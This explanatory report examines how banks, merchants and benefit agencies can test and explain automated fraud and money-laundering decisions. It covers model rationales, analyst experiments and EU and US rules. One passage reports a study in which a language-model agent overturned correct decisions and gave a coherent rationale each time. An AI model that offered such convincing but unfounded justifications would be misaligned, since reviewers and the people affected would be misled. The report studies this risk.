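Unlike a tree model, a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same alert can get different recommendations on different runs. A few matching runs are weak evidence of stability. If a model escalates an alert in 80% of runs, there is still a 33% chance that five runs will all result in escalation. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%.

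The bank also has to decide in advance which run counts. It could take the majority decision from five runs, or send the alert to an analyst whenever the runs disagree. Otherwise, someone who wants to clear an alert can rerun the model until it dismisses the alert, and the log will contain a rationale that the model really wrote.

The reasons can change between runs as well. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, had GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, score the risks described in the annual reports of Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo and the shoe company Crocs. For Crocs, it scored the change from the previous year. They treated all the text under each heading as one feature, used Shapley values to divide the score among the headings, and repeated this 30 times. Their measure of rank consistency for heading i is

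Cᵢ = average of |Rᵢ − Rᵢ*|

Here Rᵢ is the heading's rank in one run and Rᵢ* is its rank when the attributions are averaged over all 30 runs. A value of 0 means the rank never changed.

| Heading in Silicon Valley Bank's report | Average attribution | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
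| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

The ranks stayed the same when the attributions were far apart and changed when they were nearly equal, as with SHAP on ordinary tables. But the evidence comes from only three company reports, and a model can give stable reasons for a poor score. GPT-5.2 gave both banks an average score of 10 out of 10, although only Silicon Valley Bank collapsed soon afterwards. It may also have recognised that bank, because OpenAI released the model well after the collapse.

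### Removing a key fact

To test whether the transfer abroad mattered, the validator deletes it and runs the alert again. She has to delete record T7 and any mention of the transfer everywhere else, including the alert summary, and correct any balance that depends on it. She then looks at both the recommendation and the rationale.

| Recommendation | Rationale | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards dismissal | No longer mentions the transfer | The transfer mattered |
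| Stays the same | Gives other reasons | The other records are enough, or the transfer was never the reason |
| Stays the same | Still mentions the transfer | The fact is still in the file, or the model has invented it |
| Moves towards dismissal | Still mentions the transfer | The rationale does not follow from the recommendation |

In the second case, she can remove the other stated reasons too. If the model still recommends escalation once they are all gone, the rationale has omitted the real reason.

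One run with a record and one without it are not enough to show whether the record affected the model's decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticizes removal tests for overlooking the variation between identical runs. If the model escalates an alert in 90% of runs and dismisses it in the rest, a single pair of runs will go from escalation to dismissal 9% of the time even when the deleted record made no difference. The validator could instead run the model 20 times with the record and 20 times without it. If escalations fall from 18 to 9, the 95% interval for the drop is about 20 to 70 percentage points, so the record very probably mattered. She should also delete an irrelevant record as a control, which should change nothing.

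The Shapley method that Chen and Guo used is a more thorough version of this test because it scores the text with every combination of headings removed. Twenty separate records would require over a million combinations. Grouping them into the five types that Torres and her colleagues use reduces this to 32, or 640 calls to the model at 20 runs per combination. That is practical for a sample of alerts but probably not for all of them.

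### What the anti-money-laundering study found

Torres and colleagues tested their system on synthetic data. A statistical model fitted to a Danish bank's confidential records generated one set, which has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions. The rest came from AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. Where the data had dates, the researchers used the earliest 70% of alerts for training and the latest 20% for testing. They treated suspicious alerts as cases to escalate, normal ones as cases to dismiss, and borderline ones as cases to monitor.

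The evaluation compared the full system with three conventional methods and two simpler versions of itself. Recall is the share of suspicious alerts that a system escalated, and F1 combines it with precision as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
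| Graph network | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Language model with records | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Language model with records and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

For every 100 suspicious alerts, the full system would correctly escalate 75, along with about 67 harmless ones. The graph network would escalate 71 suspicious alerts and 83 harmless ones, and the rules would escalate 78 and 355. The language model alone did worse than the decision trees.

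The whole rise from 0.41 to 0.59 could come from extra information, so the comparison doesn't show that having to cite records made the model more accurate. The language model alone received only a summary of the alert and its transactions, while the version with records also received policies, customer details and past cases. The further rise to 0.62 is small, and the study gives no margin of error for it. The study also doesn't name the language models, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

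The other results concern the rationales:

| Measure | Alone | With records | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity: cited records that exist in the bundle | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support: sentences whose names and figures appear in the cited record | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Flip rate: alerts for which the system found a small change that would alter the outcome | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
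| Counterfactual faithfulness: suitable response when a key record is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical inconsistency | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A citation validity of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a simple lookup can find every citation to a nonexistent record, and a bank could reject any rationale that contains one. Evidence support is harder to achieve, and a score of 0.88 means that about one sentence in eight failed. If failures were independent, nearly two thirds of eight-sentence rationales would contain at least one failed sentence. The measure checks only whether the names and figures appear in the record, so a sentence that reverses who paid whom could still pass.

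The flip rate is a limited measure of the language model because a separate set of rules or a small scoring model determines whether a change alters the outcome. A successful flip may therefore reflect the decision boundary of that second system.

Counterfactual faithfulness comes closest to showing whether a cited record mattered. Torres and colleagues removed a key record, then checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its "rationale/decision" in the expected direction. The full system responded suitably 76% of the time, so it failed about a quarter of the tests even though it was built to pass them. The term "rationale/decision" is also ambiguous, and a model that rewrote its reasons but kept the same recommendation might count as a success. The researchers also planned to measure how often irrelevant changes altered the decision, but they report no figure, so some of the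 apparent responses may be ordinary variation between runs.

Real files would probably be harder. The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves to describe typical laundering patterns, and the simulator plants such patterns, which actual launderers try to avoid. Torres and colleagues accept that the gains may not carry over, and recommend testing the system on a bank's past alerts before it advises anyone. A bank can adopt their checks now, but it may not match their figures.

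### State tools for finding food-assistance errors

US states have begun using AI to check payments in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that a 2025 federal law will eventually make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Wrongly refusing an eligible family doesn't count towards the rate, so a state could lower its rate by refusing more people.

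Michigan's tool checks cases for discrepancies before payment, but staff make the decisions. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Vertex AI supports both generative and conventional models, so this alone does not show that a language model reads the cases. Blake reports that the tool completed 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, so the total is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

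The other states' tools are even weaker evidence about language models. Nevada's tool gives cases a risk score, and West Virginia has bought the same software. Florida set aside $4 million for a machine-learning vendor and signed the contract in September. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that this backfired, because the state's average error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%, but those figures run only to May 2026.

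SNAP errors also differ from fraud because they include underpayments and most are unintentional, as CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains. When a tool reports that a pay stub shows more income than the case file, a caseworker can compare the two documents, so verifying an error mostly means checking records and arithmetic. Fraud also involves intent, which no single record shows, so a model can cite the right pay stub and still have no good reason to call the claimant dishonest.

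Michigan has made that mistake before, with an older system that was not a language model. MiDAS, which the state introduced in 2013 to check unemployment claims, treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. It also averaged a claimant's income instead of using each paycheck, which created false discrepancies. News From The States reports that the state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Recomputing the averages would not have exposed the error, because MiDAS had calculated them correctly under a bad rule.

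Federal rules require states to get approval before using machine learning to assess SNAP benefits, and to describe how they will monitor its accuracy and audit its individual actions when someone appeals. In July 2026, ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) requested the state's approval documents, any records of fabricated outputs, and the tool's error rates for people with limited English. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. If the tool uses a language model, the state needs to store the reasons the model wrote when it flagged the case, because running it again for an appeal could produce different ones.

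## Whether explanations help fraud analysts decide

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still not help the analyst. Testing whether it helps requires comparing analysts' decisions with and without it. The best evidence comes from two experiments with one online merchant and the same three professional fraud analysts. Explanations did not significantly improve decisions in either experiment compared with showing the fraud score alone.

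### The orders that analysts see

This is the merchant whose review band runs from 500 to 617. Its random forest model scores 82.1% of orders below the band and 3.2% above it. About 15% of the orders in the band are fraudulent. For each order in the band, analysts see the addresses, items, device, location of the internet connection, and history of the card or account. They can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

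### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts review 1,300 past orders from the band. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with the score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or decline.

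| On the screen | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

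Analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Showing them the score saved 15 seconds per order but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to barely better than chance. The drop had a p-value of 0.08, so it counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10. Explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not significant even at that threshold. The paper on the follow-up experiment wrongly describes it as significant.

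The three methods often gave different reasons for the same order. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, perhaps because its explanations were so repetitive.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Accuracy treats a wrongly declined $20 order and a missed $2,000 fraud as equally bad. The 2024 follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, instead uses percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through analysts' mistakes.

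Approving a legitimate $100 order brings in $100 now and, on the study's assumptions, another $300 from the customer's later orders, for a total of $400. If an analyst declines the order, there is a 50% chance that the customer pays another way and a 90% chance that she stays with the merchant. The expected revenue is then 0.5 × $100 + 0.9 × $300 = $320, so wrongly declining the order costs the merchant $80.

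Declining a fraudulent order brings in nothing and loses nothing. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. In symbols, where each value is in dollars,

regret = [ (β + δλ) × legitimate orders declined + α × fraudulent orders approved ] / [ (1 + λ) × all legitimate orders ]

Here β = 0.5 is the chance of losing the sale, δ = 0.1 is the chance of losing the customer, λ = 3 is the customer's future orders as a multiple of this one, and α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud. Both versions of the paper print α as −3, its effect on revenue, but the formula needs +3 because a negative α would make missed fraud reduce the regret.

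Some of these values are rough estimates. Amarasinghe and colleagues report in the preprint that customers came back an average of 2.3 times in a year, which they extended to a long-term value of 3. They could not tell from the data how often declined customers paid another way, so they assumed half did. They based α on conversations with the analysts.

Suppose 100 orders of $100 include 15 frauds, so the possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. One analyst declines 10 legitimate orders and misses 8 frauds. Her accuracy is 82%, and her mistakes cost 10 × $80 + 8 × $300 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4% of possible revenue. A more lenient analyst declines only 2 legitimate orders but misses 12 frauds. His accuracy is higher, at 86%, but his mistakes cost 2 × $80 + 12 × $300 = $3,760, a regret of 11.1%. Approving every order would give 85% accuracy and a regret of 13.2%.

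### What the follow-up found

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the analysts 500 orders they had not seen before for each of seven versions of the screen. They kept the real fraud rate of about 15% and let analysts escalate orders. An escalated order counted as a correct decision but added 600 seconds to the time.

Two of the screens showed placebo explanations, which looked like the real ones but gave no information about why the order got its score. One listed features chosen at random from the model's inputs. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. The idea of placebo explanations comes from psychology. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and colleagues found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with an uninformative one.

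| On the screen | Dollar regret | Mean time | Time without escalation penalty | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 44 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 38 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 48 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 49 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
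| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 49 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 53 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The fourth column is the mean time minus 600 seconds for each escalated order.

None of the differences in regret was significant, even when the researchers tried other cost values. The score made analysts 28 seconds faster on average and raised their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. But they caught about the same share of fraud as before, and most of the improvement came from declining fewer legitimate orders, a mistake that costs less than approving a fraudulent one.

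Explanations did not measurably improve the analysts' decisions. TreeSHAP explanations slowed analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter explanations by about 14, both statistically significant increases. LIME explanations slowed them by less, and that increase was not statistically significant.

Much of the difference in time depends on the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes. Of the 28 seconds that the score saved, about 22 came from fewer escalations and 6 from faster work by the analysts. Excluding escalations, TreeSHAP added about 10 seconds to the analysts' time and took no longer than the random features, although the mean times with escalations included differ by 11 seconds. A merchant whose senior analysts settle a case in two minutes would see much smaller effects.

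Analysts felt better informed with the real explanations. Compared with the score alone, they chose "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often and gave the available information high ratings about ten points more often. They recognised the placebo explanations, which used random features, as poor. With these, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had only the order data. Yet regret with the placebos was 9.0%, about the same as with the score alone and slightly lower than with any real explanation.

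The analysts' opinions also changed between the experiments. In 2021 they liked LIME least. In the follow-up, according to the preprint, LIME made them most confident but also had the highest regret. A bank that chose an explanation method based on analysts' preferences could easily choose badly.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ mainly on the effect of the score, which reduced accuracy in the 2021 study and increased it in the follow-up. Neither found a significant difference between the score alone and the score with explanations.

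The share of fraud in the sample explains some of the gap. In 2021, analysts who saw the score declined only about 22% of the orders, although half were fraudulent. They were presumably working as they would on a normal day, when far fewer orders are fraudulent, so they missed a lot of fraud and their accuracy was low. If they had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate orders in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been much higher:

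| On the screen | 2021, as reported | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After this adjustment, the two studies agree to within three percentage points on every screen except the one showing only the score, where they differ by ten. The option to escalate explains at most two of those points, because analysts escalated only 2.2% of the orders on that screen. Chance may explain some of the rest, since the 2021 figure comes from only 200 orders, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unnaturally high fraud rate may itself have made the analysts perform worse, though it is unclear why this would affect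 the score screen most.

The adjustment also changes how to interpret the 2021 explanations, which seemed to offset harm caused by the score. If the score's result was unusually bad for some other reason, the explanations had less harm to offset.

### What three analysts can and cannot show

The follow-up is too small to rule out moderate benefits or harms. Each screen had only about 75 fraudulent orders, and missed fraud accounts for most of the regret. If all orders had the same value, the 95% margin of error for the difference in regret between two screens would be about ±3.4 percentage points, and it is probably wider with real order values. The researchers report a statistical power of almost 70% for detecting the slowdown, but do not report it for regret.

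The results suggest that explanations led analysts to catch less fraud. The analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and an average of 39% with the three real explanations. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 3. A merchant can't assume explanations are harmless just because the study found no significant effect.

This drop is hard to interpret because all three analysts saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. They declined 17% of orders with the score alone and between 12% and 16% on every later screen. They may have become more lenient as the experiment went on, regardless of what the screen showed. This could also be why they caught only 30% of the fraud when shown irrelevant details.

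Practice could affect the times in the same way. One analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Another read and double-checked the explanations, which an analyst might not do on a busy day. The analysts received no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention.

Both studies tested only lists of feature attributions, and only on orders from the review band, where the model is least certain. Such a list may be more helpful for a payment that scores 950, for example to an investigator who has to work out how a thief got into the account. The three analysts were the merchant's entire team for this work. Statistical models that allowed for differences between them gave the same results, but these models cannot show how analysts at another company would behave.

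### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Neither experiment measured this directly, because neither reported how often analysts corrected the model's mistakes. Other research gives some idea of the risk.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

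Written explanations may make people more likely to follow advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study in which people judged ideas with a language model's help. Adding a narrative explanation made them especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, and some of that advice was wrong. If fraud analysts react the same way, a fluent rationale for declining an order would increase false positives.

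A coherent rationale can accompany a poor decision. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language-model agent investigate uncertain cases from simulated payment data. The agent was right in 65.0% of them, while applying a threshold to the ordinary model's score was right in 71.7%. When the two disagreed, the agent usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time. The study involved no human analysts, so it doesn't show how many the rationales would have persuaded.

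In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP values for energy forecasts into fluent text and gave it to two language models standing in for human readers. The text did not improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, but it increased their confidence, as did a placebo text. The SHAP text also made them worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. Because no people were tested, the study is a reason to run the test with analysts rather than evidence of how analysts behave.

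*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who had to decide which internet domains to block. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust in the AI, and their decisions were no better. The participants seem to have applied their own criteria, so seeing the AI's criteria made them doubt it. Fraud analysts also have their own criteria, and a change in trust helps only if they distrust the model more when it is wrong than when it is right.

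People generally do better with AI than without it across many kinds of task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of experiments, puts the average improvement at about half a standard deviation. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied widely between experiments. Neither fraud experiment reports how well the merchant's model would have done in the review band without analysts, so it is unknown whether the analysts improved on it.

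### Other things to put on the screen

Analysts may need something other than attributions. The three analysts in the follow-up asked for ways to check an explanation against the order data, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. These requests can be met by changing the interface, even if the attributions stay the same.

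Police analysts who use AI to link crimes seem to want something similar. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that they often checked the AI's suggestions against their usual behavioural analysis, and recommended building that analysis into the tool. For a fraud team, clicking on "new device" could open the customer's device history, so that the analyst can check whether the device is new.

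Analysts can also be shown similar past cases as an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. Participants did better when they saw two similar examples or LIME's highlighting of important words. They also did better when the software highlighted words at random, so an improvement over no explanation doesn't prove that the explanation's content was responsible. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

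Analysts may also not read the explanations. Harvard Business School describes a loan-allocation experiment by Alex Chan in which people readily used an AI's predictions but were less eager to look at explanations that might expose unfairness. A bank that puts explanations behind a button should record how often analysts press it.

### Testing an analyst's screen

A bank or merchant can run a better test than either experiment because it has more cases and can take longer. The test needs at least four screens: the data alone, the data with the score, the data and score with an explanation, and the data and score with a placebo explanation. Comparing the second and third screens shows whether the explanation helps, and comparing the third and fourth shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

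Each analyst should use every screen, in an order that varies between analysts and is assigned at random, so that practice and fatigue affect all the screens equally. The sample should have the fraud rate that analysts normally face, and they should be able to escalate cases as usual. The team should measure how long senior analysts spend on escalated cases and whether they get them right, instead of assuming ten minutes and a correct answer.

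The test should compare money lost, along with the share of fraud caught, the share of legitimate cases declined and the analysts' time. The team should work out the cost of each type of mistake beforehand and try several values for any uncertain costs. With the follow-up's costs, declining an order saves money on average when the chance of fraud exceeds 80 / (80 + 300), or 21%. The team can apply that rule directly to the model's probabilities and check whether the analysts' decisions do better than the rule alone.

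Detecting a fall from 49% to 39% in the share of fraud caught, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 380 fraudulent orders per screen. At a fraud rate of 15%, that is roughly 2,550 orders per screen, five times as many as in the follow-up. Reviewing them at 50 seconds each would take 35 hours, which three analysts could fit into two days. Finding orders with reliable labels is harder. Past orders that went through are safer to use than blocked ones, provided customers have had time to dispute the charges.

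The team can measure over-reliance by running a consistency check on the analysts. Each legitimate past order is shown with a score of 510 to some analysts and 610 to others, chosen at random. If the analysts decline 10% of the orders with the lower score and 25% with the higher one, the score alone has changed the decision on 15% of legitimate orders. Repeating the test with explanations shows whether they make analysts more or less willing to resist a wrong score. The test has to use past orders, since a false score on a live order could harm a customer.

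If the explanation does no better than the placebo, the bank can take it off the routine screen and save the analysts' time. It should still store the explanation, because auditors and complaint handlers use it for other purposes.

### Human review as a safeguard

The results show that human reviewers don't always correct the model's mistakes. When they saw only the model's score, the merchant's experienced analysts missed half of the fraud in the review band and declined 12% of the legitimate orders. Only 42% of the orders they declined were fraudulent.

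The review still has some value. If all orders had the same value, approving the whole band would have a regret of about 13%, compared with the analysts' 9%. Escalation probably helps too, because a senior analyst who phones the customer gets evidence that the model never had. Reviewers who have only the model's inputs and score are in a weaker position, and showing them the model's reasons gives them no independent evidence.

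Hiding the score, as DWP does with requests for Universal Credit advances, can protect a reviewer's judgement. But without the score, the merchant's analysts took longer, escalated more orders and declined more legitimate ones. A compromise is to have analysts record a provisional decision before they see the score. The merchant can then use the log to check how often they changed their decisions after seeing it and, once the outcomes are known, whether the changes were for the better.

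Rules that require human review should specify what reviewers can find out and how long they have, and organisations should measure how often reviewers overturn wrong decisions. Human review also doesn't cover orders that the system declines automatically. In the merchant's eight weeks of data, these were the 3.2% of 231,362 orders that scored above 617, or about 7,400 orders.

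## Giving reasons to the person flagged and to supervisors

When a system declines an order automatically, no analyst reviews it, so the customer is often the only person who can notice a mistake. To do that, she has to know what the decision relied on. Suppose the online shop declines the purchase that scored 85 because it came from a new device, was for an unusual amount and was going abroad. The customer has had her phone for three years, but she cleared her browser's cookies last week, so the shop's records wrongly show it as new.

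### What a usable notice contains

If the shop sent her its attributions, she would read "new device 35, unusual amount 30, foreign delivery 10". She could not tell from this what the shop means by "new", or that correcting this one item would reverse the decision. A usable notice might read:

> We declined your order of 3 March for £240. An automated system made this decision and no employee has reviewed it. The system relied on our records, which show that the order came from a device first used on your account that day, that it cost more than you usually spend with us, and that the delivery address was abroad. The system would have accepted the order from a device you had used before, or for an amount you usually spend. A delivery address in this country would not have changed the decision. If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else, you can call the number on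 our website. An employee who can reverse the decision will check the records and answer within one working day.

The notice gives each fact in a form the customer can check. For example, she can disprove "First used on your account that day" with an order confirmation from last year. The shop can write such statements only if it traces each feature back to a record.

The third paragraph is a counterfactual explanation of a past decision. It should not promise that a similar order will go through next month, because the model or her purchase history may have changed by then.

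If the employee finds that the device is not new, the flag is cleared. The shop also has to correct the device record, or the customer's next order will be flagged too. If the shop had labeled the declined order as fraud in the training data, it should change that label.

Many wrongly flagged customers, such as one sending a birthday present to her sister in Canada, will find nothing to correct. They need a way to provide evidence the model didn't have. For example, the shop could call the phone number it has had on file for years and ask the customer to confirm the order.

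The shop should record how many people appeal and how many succeed, but the success rate applies only to those who appealed. If 200 of 4,995 wrongly flagged customers appeal and 150 succeed, the shop leaves 4,845 mistakes uncorrected.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

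*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), settles much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

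A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give a woman it had scored. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check what the company told her.

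The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the system had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company could not refuse to explain because the system was complex. The Court added that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

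The shop's notice would probably meet this standard, since it lists the facts and the changes that would have mattered. The bare list of attributions looks much weaker. The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be faithful to the model, although the Court did not discuss SHAP or any other explanation method. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal.

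It is less certain how much of fraud detection this covers. The clearest case is an order that the system declines on its own, whereas an analyst decides orders in the review band. However, the supplier of a score may be covered even if another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, explains that under a 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. It is also unclear whether declining one purchase affects a customer significantly enough to be covered. CK's contract was small, but the Court did not discuss how serious an effect must be.

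### What the AI Act adds for benefit claimants

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, gives people a right to an explanation even if a human makes the final decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the affected person considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

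The list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes AI that assesses creditworthiness, but that entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A claimant may therefore have a right under Article 86 if an official stops their benefit after a model's warning, while a bank customer generally has to rely on the GDPR if a fraud model blocks their payment. If an agency only opens an investigation, it could argue that it has not yet made a decision with significant effects.

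It is also unclear when claimants can start using this right. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

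The Act will apply to most high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A claimant flagged by an older, unchanged model might therefore have no right under Article 86 until then. Fraud teams often retrain their models, and the amended text does not make clear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

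### When a bank suspects money laundering

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, lets banks use AI to make decisions about customers under three conditions. The system may use only data the bank obtained through the customer checks the regulation requires. A person must meaningfully intervene in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer must be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

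The last condition has an exception for suspicion reports, which banks must send to a national financial intelligence unit. A separate article prohibits the bank from telling the customer or other outsiders that it is assessing her transactions for suspicion, or that it has sent or will send a report. The bank must hold a suspicious transaction until it has sent the report. If the unit gives no contrary instructions within three working days, the bank may let the payment go ahead after assessing the risk. The customer may therefore wait several days without an explanation.

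If the bank explained every delay except those involving customers it had reported, a customer who got no explanation could infer that she had been reported. One way to prevent this is to send the same vague message to a wider group. If 100 customers receive it and the bank has reported five of them, each can infer only a 5% chance that she has been reported. But the other 95 also get no explanation, and some of them may be entitled to one.

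The prohibition does not seem to prevent a bank from warning a likely victim. If the bank stops the £900 transfer to protect the sender, it can presumably tell her that both her phone and the payee are new to her account, but it cannot tell her that it has reported the payee.

The bank must record each assessment for suspicion, including the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to send a report. It must keep the record unredacted for five years after the customer relationship ends or the one-off transaction takes place. Supervisors can therefore examine reasons that the customer may never see. For an AI system, the bank should store the score, the explanation and the model version with this record.

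### What US bank supervisors expect

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

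The guidance sets no enforceable standards and states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) specifies that this applies to such a failure "alone". A footnote allows for action if poor model risk management leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore cannot object merely because a bank skipped a recommended test, but can object if skipping it led to an unsafe practice.

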